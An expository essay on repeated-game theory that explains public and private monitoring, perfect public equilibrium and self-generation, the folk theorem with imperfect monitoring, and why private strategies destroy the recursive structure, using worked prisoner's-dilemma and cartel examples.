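# Why repeated games with private strategies lose their recursive structure, and what that costs in tractability

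## Repeated games, monitoring, and public and private strategies

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game in every period, and each cares about the payoffs of all periods. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, describes repeated games as economists' basic model of long-run relationships. Economists apply them to collusion between firms, agreements between employers and workers that no court enforces, and informal insurance among neighbours. Play in one period doesn't change the game played in the next, so the periods are linked only because players learn something about what the others did and can make their later behaviour depend on it.

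A repeated game is easier to analyse when all players base their behaviour on a record they can all see, because the game that follows any such record is the same as the original game. This property, called recursive structure, lets a theorist find the possible equilibrium payoffs by a form of dynamic programming, which splits a long problem into today's decision and the value of everything after it. When players also act on things that only they know, the property generally fails, and nobody has yet found an equally tractable description of all the equilibria.

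### The stage game and its repetition

The one-period game that the players repeat is the stage game. It consists of a set of players, a finite set of actions for each of them, and a payoff to each player from every combination of actions. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). One common version has these payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell:

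| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 plays D | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gets one unit more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the game is played once, both defect and get 0, although both would get 1 if they cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

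Repetition brings in the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives next period's payoff relative to this period's. A player who receives payoffs u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on has the discounted average payoff

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor (1 − δ) puts repeated-game payoffs on the same scale as stage-game payoffs, so a payoff of 1 in every period has an average of 1.

Suppose both players see all past actions and follow grim trigger, which means they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. A player who keeps to the rule gets 1. A player who defects gets 2 once and 0 from then on, which averages to 2(1 − δ). Keeping to the rule is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. Levin's *Repeated Games II* (2006) derives the same threshold for the same payoffs.

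Repetition can achieve only payoff pairs that are feasible and individually rational. A pair is feasible if it is a weighted average of payoff pairs from the table. Players can produce such averages by varying their actions over time or by following a coin toss that both can see. A pair is individually rational if it gives every player at least the minmax payoff, since no player will accept less. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who anticipates their actions and responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0, since a defector never gets less. The feasible and individually rational pairs here form a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (3/2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3/2).

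By the folk theorem, when players see all past actions and are patient enough, any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minmax payoff are the average payoffs of some equilibrium of the repeated game. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved this for equilibria in which every threat is credible. Their proof covers all two-player games, and games with more players if the set of individually rational payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

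The proof is short for the prisoner's dilemma. Manea (2016) points out in *Repeated Games* that mutual defection is an equilibrium of the stage game and also holds each player to the minmax payoff, so permanent defection is both credible and the harshest punishment available. In other games, punishing may hurt the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin address this with two-player strategies in which both players minmax each other for a fixed number of periods after any deviation, then return to the original path. If either player deviates during the punishment, it starts again.

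All of these constructions require the players to agree on which phase of play they are in. Every player has to notice a deviation and know that the others have noticed it too. Otherwise, one player will be punishing while another still expects cooperation.

### What the players see

Monitoring refers to what players learn about each other's actions. Under perfect monitoring they see the actions themselves, while under imperfect public monitoring they all see the same noisy signal of those actions. The textbook case, from Edward Green and Robert Porter, is a cartel whose members secretly choose how much to produce and then observe the market price. The firms cannot tell whether a low price means that someone overproduced or that demand was weak, but they can still act together. If the price falls below an agreed level, they all start a price war in the same period, and they later all end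 it in the same period.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showed in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that, under certain conditions, the folk theorem still holds when players see only a noisy public signal of each other's actions, so they can still sustain cooperation. The main condition is that the signal lets players statistically distinguish one player's deviations from another's.

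Under private monitoring, each player receives a signal that the others do not see. The leading example is secret price cutting, which goes back to Stigler (1964), who argued that policing a collusive agreement is a problem in the theory of information. Each firm can offer its customers discounts that its rivals do not observe. A firm observes its own sales, which fall when a rival undercuts it but also when demand is weak. As Matsushima and Kandori (1998) describe in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, firms with low sales may therefore suspect price cutting while others do not. A firm with low sales does not know whether its rival's sales were also low, or whether the rival expects a price war.

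The example has counterparts in real markets. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) describe cartels whose members settled prices bilaterally with industrial buyers, so neither prices nor each firm's sales were public. The members monitored the agreement by comparing sales with quotas, but each firm reported its own sales and the others mostly could not verify the figures. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, lists trade in goods of uncertain quality and errors of observation as further applications.

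Modellers treat the figures in the payoff table as expected payoffs, while the payoff a player actually receives depends only on its own action and its signal. Otherwise, a player who knew its own payoff might be able to work out from the table what the other player had done. Take a prisoner's dilemma with a public signal that is either good or bad, and let the probability of a good signal be 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.6 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. By Levin's formulas, a cooperator then receives 5/3 after a good signal and −5 after a bad one, while a defector receives 3.6 or −0.4. A cooperator's expected payoff is therefore 1 if the other player cooperates and −1 if the other defects, and a defector's is 2 or 0, as in the table. The payoff a player receives tells it nothing about the other's action beyond what the signal already showed.

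### Public and private strategies

The public history is the record of all public signals so far. A player's private history is the record of its own past actions and of every signal it has seen, public or not. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each private history. A strategy is public if it depends only on the public history, and private if it also depends on something only that player knows.

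It is easy to confuse this with the difference between public and private monitoring. Whether signals are private is a fact about the players' surroundings. Whether strategies are private is a fact about how the players choose to behave, and the two can come in any combination:

| | Behaviour depends only on the public history | Behaviour also depends on private information |
|---|---|---|
| All signals public | Every firm starts a price war when the market price falls below an agreed level | A player acts on the public signal and on what it happened to play last period |
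| All signals private | Behaviour can depend only on the date | A firm cuts its price after a fall in its own sales |

When all signals are private, there is no public history, so public strategies can depend only on the date. If both players use such strategies, nothing a player does today can affect how the other behaves tomorrow, and in the prisoner's dilemma both will defect in every period. Cooperation under purely private monitoring therefore requires private strategies.

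Strategies can be private even when all signals are public, because imperfect monitoring hides actions from everyone except the player who took them. A player that never randomises gains nothing from knowing its own past actions, since its plan and the public signals already determine them. As Manea shows, a public strategy therefore exists that produces the same behaviour. Once a player randomises, the public signals no longer determine its actions, and only that player knows which ones it took.

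Suppose that in the first period of the noisy prisoner's dilemma above, each player tosses a fair coin to decide between C and D, and the public signal is good. If player 2 cooperated, the probability that player 1 also cooperated is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. If player 2 defected, the probability that player 1 cooperated is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 per cent. Player 2's belief about player 1 therefore depends on player 2's own action as well as on the public signal.

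Player 2 can ignore its own past action if player 1's second action depends on the signal alone, but if it depends on how player 1's coin fell, player 2 predicts it better by remembering how its own coin fell. Either player's use of private information can therefore give the other a reason to use its own.

Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi (2001), in *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, constructed a two-period game in which this mutual dependence is sustained in equilibrium. Their stage game amounts to rock, paper, scissors in which the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both players get 0 if they tie. In its only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3, and each has an expected payoff of 1.

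The players could do better if an outsider picked one of the six combinations without a tie, all equally likely, and privately told each player only its own move. A player told "rock" knows that the other was told paper or scissors, with equal probability. If the other player follows its recommendation, rock yields 3/2 on average, scissors 1 and paper 1/2, so the player follows the advice. Private recommendations that every player wants to follow, given that the others follow theirs, form a correlated equilibrium. This one gives each player 3/2 on average.

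In the two-period game no outsider gives advice, and the players' memories of their own random choices take its place. Between the periods the players hear one public announcement and learn nothing else. The announcement is "there was no tie", "player 1 did not win" or "player 2 did not win". Two of the three are true after any first round, and chance selects one of those two. In the equilibrium each player chooses among the three actions with equal probability in the first round. If the announcement is that there was no tie, each repeats its own first action. A player who chose rock then knows that the other chose paper or scissors and will repeat that action, which is the same position as that of a player whom the outsider told "rock". After either of the other announcements, the players each move one place round the cycle of actions, in opposite directions, which also rules out a tie.

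If the players had used public strategies, they would have had to play the stage game's Nash equilibrium in the second round after every announcement, earning 1 each. The main finding of *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) is that private strategies can also raise payoffs in infinitely repeated games.

In these examples a player randomises afresh in each period, which game theorists call a behaviour strategy. A player could instead use a mixed strategy, drawing one complete plan at random before the game begins and following it to the end. Each such plan involves no further randomising and so has a public equivalent. The working paper *Equivalence of public mixed-strategies and private behavior strategies* (2002) therefore concludes that requiring mixed strategies to be public is no restriction. The player still has private information, because only they know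 which plan they drew.

### Equilibrium when players know different things

A Nash equilibrium of the repeated game requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy at the outset, so it allows threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. Under perfect monitoring, the usual way to rule out such threats is subgame perfection, which requires a Nash equilibrium after every history. When actions are hidden, subgame perfection rules out few of them, because a new subgame can begin only when all players know everything that has happened, and there may be no such point after the game starts.

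A perfect public equilibrium (PPE) is a set of public strategies that form a Nash equilibrium from every public history onward. The condition makes sense even though the actions behind the public history are hidden, because everyone knows the history itself. Mailath and Morris (2006) call it both natural and relatively easy to check. It is enough to check deviations to other public strategies, because a player always has a public strategy among its best replies when everyone else uses one.

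Private strategies require the broader concept of sequential equilibrium. Each player holds beliefs about the others' private histories that are consistent with the strategies and with what the player has seen. Given those beliefs, the player's strategy must be optimal at every one of its own private histories. Every PPE is a sequential equilibrium, but the rock, paper, scissors example shows that some sequential equilibria are not PPEs.

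With three or more players, two of them may be able to use private information that the third lacks to coordinate a punishment that holds the third below the minmax payoff. This cannot happen in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, because a player can always secure the minmax payoff of 0 by defecting.

In a PPE, anyone who knows the strategies and has seen the public signals can predict how each player will behave from then on, including the probabilities with which they will randomise. In the rock, paper, scissors equilibrium, the announcement alone is not enough. Predicting player 1's second-round action also requires knowing player 1's first action, and judging whether the second-round action is sensible requires knowing player 1's beliefs about player 2's first action. Over many periods, the hidden actions and beliefs to keep track of accumulate.

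## How public histories make dynamic programming possible

Dynamic programming began as a method for a single decision-maker. Richard Bellman's principle of optimality is that, whatever the first decision was, the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal for the problem that remains. The decision-maker therefore needs to know only the current state, meaning whatever in the past still affects the future, and the value of behaving optimally from that state on. If V(s) is the value of state s, and p(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, then

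V(s) = max over a of [(1 − δ)u(s, a) + δ Σ p(s′|s, a)V(s′)].

In a repeated game, unlike a single-player decision problem, each player optimises against others who are doing the same, so today's actions must form an equilibrium and not just maximise one player's payoff. A repeated game also usually has many equilibria, so the future has a set of possible values instead of one. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, dealt with both differences by applying the recursion to sets of payoffs. Their paper concerns pure strategies, in which players do not randomise, but the method works for every perfect public equilibrium (PPE).

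### Continuation payoffs in place of histories

Suppose the players follow a perfect public equilibrium (PPE) and have seen a sequence of public signals. Those signals alone determine what the strategies prescribe from here on, so no player can predict the others better by remembering its own past actions. By the definition of a PPE, the continuation strategies form a Nash equilibrium after this history and every longer one. The game ahead has the same stage game, signals, discount factor and infinite horizon as the original, so continuation play is also a PPE of the original game.

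It follows that a player choosing an action today needs to know only one thing about the future, namely which continuation payoff will follow each signal. Let v be the list of the players' payoffs in the PPE, a their actions today, p(y|a) the probability of signal y, and w(y) the continuation payoffs after y. Then

v = (1 − δ)u(a) + δ Σ p(y|a)w(y).

No player may gain by deviating today, so for every player i and every other action a′ᵢ,

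vᵢ ≥ (1 − δ)uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + δ Σ p(y|a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)wᵢ(y),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions. The deviation changes today's payoff and the probabilities of the signals, but it does not change w, because the others respond only to the signal. If players randomise today, the formulas use expected values, and the constraint applies to every action that a player might take.

Levin compares w(y) to the rewards that an employer promises an employee for good results. But no court enforces the players' promises, so the players can promise only payoffs that are themselves equilibrium payoffs.

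The prisoner's dilemma with perfect monitoring and δ = 1/2 is an example. The most that player 1 can get without pushing player 2 below the minmax payoff is 3/2, which leaves player 2 with 0. To reach these payoffs, player 1 defects today and player 2 cooperates, which gives them 2 and −1. If both follow this plan, they cooperate from tomorrow and get 1 each per period. Otherwise they defect forever. Player 1's discounted average is 2/2 + 1/2 = 3/2 and player 2's is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0. Player 2 would also get 0 by defecting today, so player 2's incentive constraint holds with equality. Player 1 would lose by cooperating today.

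### Self-generation and the largest fixed point

The decomposition needs continuation payoffs that are already known to be equilibrium payoffs, which seems circular. Abreu and colleagues avoided this by first asking what the players could achieve if they could promise any continuation payoffs in an arbitrary set W. Let B(W) be the set of payoffs v for which some actions a and continuation payoffs w(y) in W satisfy both conditions above. A set W is self-generating if it lies inside B(W), so that the players can support every payoff in W with one period's play and continuation payoffs from W.

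The central theorem is that every payoff in a bounded self-generating set W is a PPE payoff. The proof constructs strategies that achieve any given v in W. Players first play the actions that support v. After signal y, the promised payoff w(y) is also in W, so it also has supporting actions and promises. Repeating this step gives an action for every public history. The incentive constraint holds at every step, so no player can gain by deviating once and then returning to the strategy. With discounting and bounded payoffs, this also rules out gains from longer deviations.

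The set has to be bounded because promised payoffs could otherwise grow forever. Wolitzky notes that players might "support" a payoff of v today by promising v/δ tomorrow and v/δ² the day after, without anyone ever receiving the payoff.

In Levin's simplest example, the set consisting of (0, 0) and (1, 1) is self-generating in the prisoner's dilemma with perfect monitoring if δ is at least 1/2. Mutual defection supports (0, 0) when the continuation payoffs are (0, 0) whatever happens. Mutual cooperation supports (1, 1) when the continuation payoffs are (1, 1) if both cooperate and (0, 0) otherwise. At δ = 1/2, these two payoff pairs also support (3/2, 0), as calculated above, and by symmetry (0, 3/2). All four corners of the feasible and individually rational set are then PPE payoffs, and a public coin toss at the start gives the players any average of them. One can therefore compute the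 whole set of PPE payoffs at this discount factor without listing strategies.

The set E of all PPE payoffs is self-generating, since every PPE breaks down into today's play and continuation payoffs that are again in E. By the theorem, E also contains every other bounded self-generating set. It is therefore the largest one, and it satisfies E = B(E), the counterpart of Bellman's equation.

From the same facts, we can compute E by starting with the set V of all feasible payoffs, which contains E, and applying B repeatedly. Enlarging the set of possible promises never removes a supported payoff, so each new set still contains E. Each set also lies inside the one before, because B(V) contains only feasible payoffs. The sets shrink to a limit, and promises in the limit still support every payoff in it, because the constraints are weak inequalities and there are finitely many actions and signals.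 The limit is therefore self-generating, so it lies inside E. Since it also contains E, it equals E.

### What the proof depends on

The players must have a commonly known history, or they could not all know which continuation payoffs apply.

The set of equilibria must also be the same after every history, or E could not appear on both sides of E = B(E). In a game with a known last period, the set of equilibria depends on how many periods remain, so a theorist has to work backwards through a series of different sets.

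Finally, the players' actions must be independent given the public history. Players may randomise, but nothing a player privately remembers then helps predict what the others will do next. Today's play is therefore a Nash equilibrium of a one-period game with payoffs (1 − δ)u(a) + δ Σ p(y|a)w(y). With private histories, both this condition and the first generally fail.

Independence can be relaxed somewhat. Prokopovych and Smith (2003), in *Subgame Perfect Correlated Equilibria in Repeated Games*, studied games in which all past actions are public and a device sends each player a private message at the start of every period. They assumed that the device generates its messages by a known rule based on past actions, and that players ignore old messages. The correlation therefore lasts only one period, and no private information carries over into the next. This preserves the recursion, with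 a correlated equilibrium of the one-period game replacing a Nash equilibrium.

The method finds only the payoffs of public strategies, and players who randomise can sometimes achieve other payoffs, as Sugaya and Wolitzky note in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives* (2025).

### A noisy prisoner's dilemma

Suppose now that the players see only a public signal. It is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.5 if one defects and 0.1 if both do. The simplest way to sustain cooperation is grim trigger, with the first bad signal setting off the punishment. If V is the payoff while they are still cooperating, then V = (1 − δ) + 0.9δV, which gives

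V = (1 − δ)/(1 − 0.9δ).

A player who defects once gets 2(1 − δ) + 0.5δV. This is no more than V if δ is at least 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

Mailath and Morris describe a public strategy profile as an automaton, a list of states with a rule for moving between them, and checking it means checking one static game for each state. This profile has only two states, cooperation and punishment. In the punishment state the future is fixed, so both defect as they would in the stage game. In the cooperation state at δ = 0.9, V is about 0.53, and the payoffs including the future are:

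| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.14, 0.44 |
| Player 1 plays D | 0.44, 0.14 | 0.05, 0.05 |

Cooperation is now each player's best action whatever the other does, but the profile is still wasteful. Bad signals occur even if nobody defects, so the players eventually punish each other, and the more patient they are, the more weight they put on the punishment. At δ = 0.99 the payoff is only about 0.09.

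The players can do better with a public coin toss that sometimes lets a bad signal go unpunished, but the need to deter defection limits how much better. Defecting gains a player 1 today, which has weight 1 − δ, and raises the probability of a bad signal by 0.4. If the continuation payoff falls by d after a bad signal, deterrence requires 0.4δd ≥ 1 − δ, so δd must be at least 2.5(1 − δ). Players who both cooperate still see a bad signal one time in ten, so they expect to lose at least 0.25(1 − δ). Each period of mutual cooperation is therefore worth at most 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

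The equilibrium payoff does not depend on the discount factor δ. At δ = 0.9 the players punish after about 37 per cent of bad signals, and at δ = 0.99 after about 3 per cent, but players who care more about the future lose more from each punishment. Wolitzky derives the general formula for a similar game. With the payoffs used here, the formula gives 1 − (1 − p)/(p − q), where the probability of a good signal is p if both players cooperate and q if one defects. No other strongly symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies gives a higher payoff. In a strongly symmetric equilibrium, both players take the same action after every history, so they always have the same continuation payoff.

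Applying the operator B repeatedly gives the same answer. With B restricted to symmetric play, the calculation starts from the interval of payoffs from 0 to 1. As long as the interval is wide enough for the necessary fall d, each application leaves the bottom at 0 and moves the top to 0.75(1 − δ) plus δ times its previous value. At δ = 0.9 the top goes from 1 to 0.975, then to about 0.953, and after 31 rounds it is within 0.01 of 0.75. At δ = 0.75 the necessary fall is 0.833. The top drops to 0.938, 0.891, 0.855 and then 0.829, which makes the interval too narrow to deter defection. From then on the players can support only mutual defection, and the interval shrinks towards 0.

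The best equilibrium uses only the two ends of the payoff interval, 0.75 and 0, as continuation payoffs. Abreu and colleagues call this a bang-bang property. It holds generally with a public coin, because the players can replace any intermediate continuation payoff with a lottery over extreme payoffs that has the same average.

Treating the players differently doesn't help here. One bad signal has to deter both, so both continuation payoffs must fall after it, by at least 2d in total. Periods in which only one player cooperates yield a total of 1. The two players' payoffs in a pure-strategy PPE therefore add up to at most 1.5, whatever the discount factor.

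### The folk theorem and its identification conditions

The loss in this example arises because the signal does not show who defected. Suppose instead that each player has a separate public signal, which is good with probability 0.9 if that player cooperates and 0.5 if not, and that the players can pay each other money. Following a construction of Wolitzky's, let a player with a bad signal pay the other 2.5. A cooperator then expects to pay 0.25 and a defector 1.25, and the difference cancels the gain from defecting. Each payment goes to the other player, so both get 1 on average and nothing is lost. Sufficiently patient players make the payments because refusing leads to permanent defection.

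Patient players can do without money, because they can transfer continuation payoffs. A player who owes something cooperates for a while as the other defects. Fudenberg and colleagues made this idea general. They needed two kinds of identification condition:

- Individual full rank means that the signal distributions from a player's different actions are linearly independent, given what the others do. No action then looks like another action or a random mixture of others, so the players can deter every deviation with suitable continuation payoffs.
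- Pairwise full rank means that the players can also tell one player's deviations from another's. List the signal probabilities for each action of player i, and then for each action of player j, holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. The combined list must have rank |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1, where |Aᵢ| is the number of actions of player i. One is subtracted because both halves of the list contain the case in which nobody deviates.

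In the prisoner's dilemma, pairwise full rank requires a rank of 3 and thus at least three possible signals. A single signal that is either good or bad cannot satisfy it, but a separate signal for each player gives four combinations and does. Pairwise identifiability, the part of the condition that concerns telling players apart, requires the rank of the combined list to equal the sum of the two players' separate ranks minus one. It can therefore hold even if some of a player's own actions look alike. The blog post *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010) recounts how the three theorists used this reasoning to explain why inefficiency persists in an earlier partnership example by Radner, Myerson and Maskin. They attributed it to the example's relatively few public outcomes.

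One version of the theorem applies when the set of feasible and individually rational payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players and every efficient action profile has pairwise full rank. Under these conditions, patient players can attain any payoffs in the interior of that set that are better for everyone than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Extending the result down to the minmax payoffs requires a further condition, such as individual full rank for the punishing players when they minmax someone. This condition is unnecessary in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection already gives the minmax payoffs.

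The proof uses self-generation instead of explicit punishment phases. It shows that a set W with a smooth boundary, such as a disc, inside the feasible and individually rational set is self-generating when δ is close to 1. The hard cases are the points on the edge of W. To support such a point v, the players choose actions whose stage payoffs lie outside the disc. Since v is an average of today's payoffs and the expected continuation payoffs, the expected continuation payoffs must lie slightly inside the disc, at a distance proportional to 1 − δ. Incentives require the continuation payoffs to vary with the signal, also by an amount proportional to 1 − δ. Pairwise full rank lets this variation run parallel to the edge, as a transfer between players. The disc has room for variation in that direction proportional to the square root of 1 − δ, which is far larger than 1 − δ when δ is near 1. If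 1 − δ is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01. The continuation payoffs therefore stay inside W, and by the theorem on self-generation every payoff in W is an equilibrium payoff.

The result is approximate. Levin explains that when any signal can follow any actions, players cannot reach a payoff like (1, 1) exactly. Because (1, 1) is a corner of the feasible set, they can average it only by receiving it in every period. The continuation payoffs would then have to be (1, 1) after every signal, so nothing would deter defection. For points between corners, *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (2006) gives a sufficient condition for attaining first-best outcomes exactly, with all continuation payoffs on the efficient frontier.

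### Computing the set for a given discount factor

The folk theorem concerns the limit as players become very patient. For a fixed δ there is usually no formula for E, so it has to be computed numerically by iterating B. Most of the early algorithms assumed perfect monitoring, and one for imperfect public monitoring, by Goldlücke and Kranz, let players pay each other. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (Karabegovic, 2024) does without such payments. It covers two players with up to three actions each and up to four signals, and it assumes pure strategies and a public coin.

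With the coin, every set in the iteration is a polygon. For each pair of actions, the program finds the continuation payoffs in the current polygon that satisfy the incentive constraints, and calculates the payoffs they support. It then joins the results for all pairs into a new polygon. The number of corners grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma with two signals and δ = 0.9, the exact calculation took about 64 hours to reach the 17th round. With an option that drops corners with little effect on the shape, the time fell to about 10 minutes and the iteration converged by the 44th round. At δ = 0.8 and below, only mutual defection was left.

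In that game, the probability of a good signal is 2/3 if both players cooperate and 1/2 if only one does. For these figures, Wolitzky's formula gives a best strongly symmetric payoff of 0. Any gain over mutual defection has to come from periods in which one player cooperates alone, so the search must include asymmetric play, which a calculation by hand could miss. In a second example, two firms choose among three output levels and see four possible signals. At δ = 0.9 the equilibrium payoffs fill almost the entire feasible and individually rational set, but at δ = 0.5 only the stage game's Nash equilibrium remains.

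An exact run that stops after finitely many rounds gives an upper bound, since every polygon in the sequence contains E. Dropping corners weakens that guarantee, because the smaller polygon may leave out some equilibrium payoffs. Karabegovic lists an approximation from inside and an extension to more than two players as future work.

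## Why private histories break the recursion

Self-generation works because each public signal starts a new game that all the players recognise as identical to the original. When players act on private histories, no event in the game does this. Kandori traced the complexity of games with private monitoring to "the lack of common information shared by players". Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, more specifically blamed the players' lack of common knowledge about whether cooperation is to continue or a punishment is to start.

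Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and after each period each privately receives a signal about the other's action. A good signal indicates cooperation and a bad signal indicates defection, but each signal is wrong with probability 0.1. Given the actions, the errors are independent, so one player's signal gives no further information about the other's. Each player uses grim trigger, which here means cooperating until their first bad signal and then defecting forever.

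### The argument in four steps

Each of the following steps removes something that the public method needs.

1. Each player's continuation strategy depends on a private history. Public signals therefore no longer determine the continuation payoffs w(y) that the method attaches to them.
2. Past play makes the private histories correlated. Continuation play is then a correlated equilibrium, in which the histories take the place of an outsider's private recommendations. The players' actions are no longer independent given what everyone knows, so today's play need not be a Nash equilibrium of a one-period game.
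3. The correlation changes with the date and with the strategies. Players start the game with no private information and continue it with a great deal, so the continuation problem is not the original problem. The same set E can no longer stand on both sides of E = B(E).
4. No player knows which combination of continuation strategies is in force. Each has to infer the others' histories from its own, and the inference depends on the whole strategy profile. A theorist can therefore no longer check incentives one period at a time against promises that everyone knows.

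The table below follows two players who both play grim trigger. Players are "cooperating" until they see a bad signal and "punishing" from then on. The last two columns give the probability that the other player is cooperating, first for a player who is cooperating and then for one who is punishing.

| Start of period | Both cooperating | Only one cooperating | Both punishing | Other cooperates, if I do | Other cooperates, if I punish |
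|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.164 | 0.180 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.531 | 0.134 | 0.334 | 0.89 | 0.17 |

In period 2 the players' situations are still independent, because both cooperated in period 1 and the errors are independent. From period 3 on they are correlated, because a player who punishes in period 2 defects, and nine times out of ten the other player then gets a bad signal. This correlation is endogenous, meaning that it comes from the play itself, since the monitoring technology has no correlation built in.

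A private history thus determines what the player does next and is also evidence about what the other player will do, like the outsider's advice in rock, paper, scissors. Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, conclude that the continuation of a sequential equilibrium under private monitoring is a correlated equilibrium, not a sequential one, with private histories as the correlating device. They credit the version of Kandori's survey published in 2002 with the observation that this device becomes increasingly complex over time.

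Under grim trigger the device is still fairly simple, since each player is either cooperating or punishing, but a general strategy can treat every private history differently. With two actions and two signals, a player has four possible combinations of action and signal each period, so there are 4ᵗ private histories after t periods, or more than a million after ten. A public signal with two values produces only 1,024 public histories in ten periods. But public histories also multiply exponentially, and the public method still works because the original game begins again after every one of them, so the larger number of private histories is not what breaks the recursion.

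Putting correlated equilibria on both sides of the equation would not repair it. Continuation play would then be of the right kind, but the players could not choose the correlation freely. No outsider sends them new messages, so they can correlate their actions only through their memories of earlier play. They cannot use a correlated equilibrium as a continuation if it requires a different joint distribution of messages from the one those memories provide, whatever its payoffs.

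Endogenous correlation can also let two players hold a third below the minmax payoff. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails while player 3 chooses left or right. Player 3 loses 1 if it chooses left and the others both choose heads, or if it chooses right and they both choose tails. Otherwise it gets 0. If players 1 and 2 randomise independently, the largest expected loss they can force on player 3 is 1/4. If their private histories let them both choose heads half the time and both choose tails the other half, without player 3 knowing which, the expected loss is 1/2. The paper *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to the minmax payoff?* gives examples of equilibrium payoffs strictly below the minmax payoff even when monitoring is almost perfect. The problem does not arise with public strategies, because what matters for forecasting play is then commonly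 known.

### What a player has to infer

Kandori (2008), in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, observes that each player under private monitoring has to draw statistical inferences about the others' plans, because those plans depend on signals that the player did not see. The inferences soon become complicated even when the strategies are simple. After two periods of grim trigger, player 1 can have any of these histories:

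| Period 1 | Period 2 | Player 1's next action | Probability that player 2 is cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, good signal | Cooperated, good signal | Cooperate | 0.89 |
| Cooperated, good signal | Cooperated, bad signal | Defect | 0.45 |
| Cooperated, bad signal | Defected, good signal | Defect | 0.10 |
| Cooperated, bad signal | Defected, bad signal | Defect | 0.05 |

The figure of 0.45 comes from two applications of Bayes' rule. At the start of period 2, player 1 thought it 90 per cent likely that player 2 was cooperating. A bad signal could mean that player 2 cooperated and the signal was wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or that player 2 punished and the signal was right, with probability 0.1 × 0.9, so the two are equally likely. If player 2 cooperated, player 2 received a good signal with probability 0.9, because player 1 also cooperated. The probability that player 2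 will cooperate in period 3 is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

Three of the four histories lead to the same action but to different beliefs. To know whether defecting is optimal, we must check it at each of these beliefs and at those that arise in later periods. Mailath and Morris point out that under private monitoring an automaton still describes how the players behave, but verifying that their behaviour is optimal also requires knowing how each player's beliefs about the others' states evolve.

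Beliefs depend on the strategies as well as the history. Suppose player 2 starts to punish only after two bad signals in a row. Player 1 cooperates twice and sees a good signal and then a bad one, as in the second row. Player 2 was certain to cooperate in both periods, so the bad signal was an error, and the probability that player 2 has seen two bad signals is only 0.01. Player 1 therefore believes that player 2 will cooperate with probability 0.99, compared with 0.45 after the same history under the earlier strategy. Working out what a private history implies thus requires first specifying what everyone does after every history.

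### Why nobody starts the punishment

Grim trigger fails as early as the second period. Suppose player 1 sees a bad signal at the end of period 1. Player 2 was certain to cooperate, so player 1 knows the signal was an error. Player 1 also cooperated, so player 2 saw a good signal with probability 0.9 and will cooperate again with that probability. Player 1 would hold the same belief after a good signal. Its best replies are therefore the same after either signal, so it cannot be strictly optimal to defect after a bad signal and cooperate after a good one.

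With δ = 0.9, the players' average payoffs from any point on depend as follows on whether each is still cooperating:

| | Player 2 cooperating | Player 2 punishing |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperating | 0.40, 0.40 | −0.11, 0.22 |
| Player 1 punishing | 0.22, −0.11 | 0, 0 |

If player 1 ignores the bad signal and keeps playing grim trigger as if the signal had been good, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.40 − 0.1 × 0.11, or about 0.35. Punishing yields 0.9 × 0.22, or about 0.20. Player 1 therefore prefers not to punish, and so does player 2 in the same position. But if neither punishes after a bad signal in period 1, both can defect in that period without being punished.

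Changing the discount factor does not help, because less patient players find defection more attractive after a good signal as well as after a bad one. At a δ of about 0.65, a player who puts a probability of 0.9 on the other player cooperating is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and could choose to punish only after a bad signal. But one period later, after two good signals, that probability is slightly lower, at 0.889, so the player prefers to defect although grim trigger requires cooperation.

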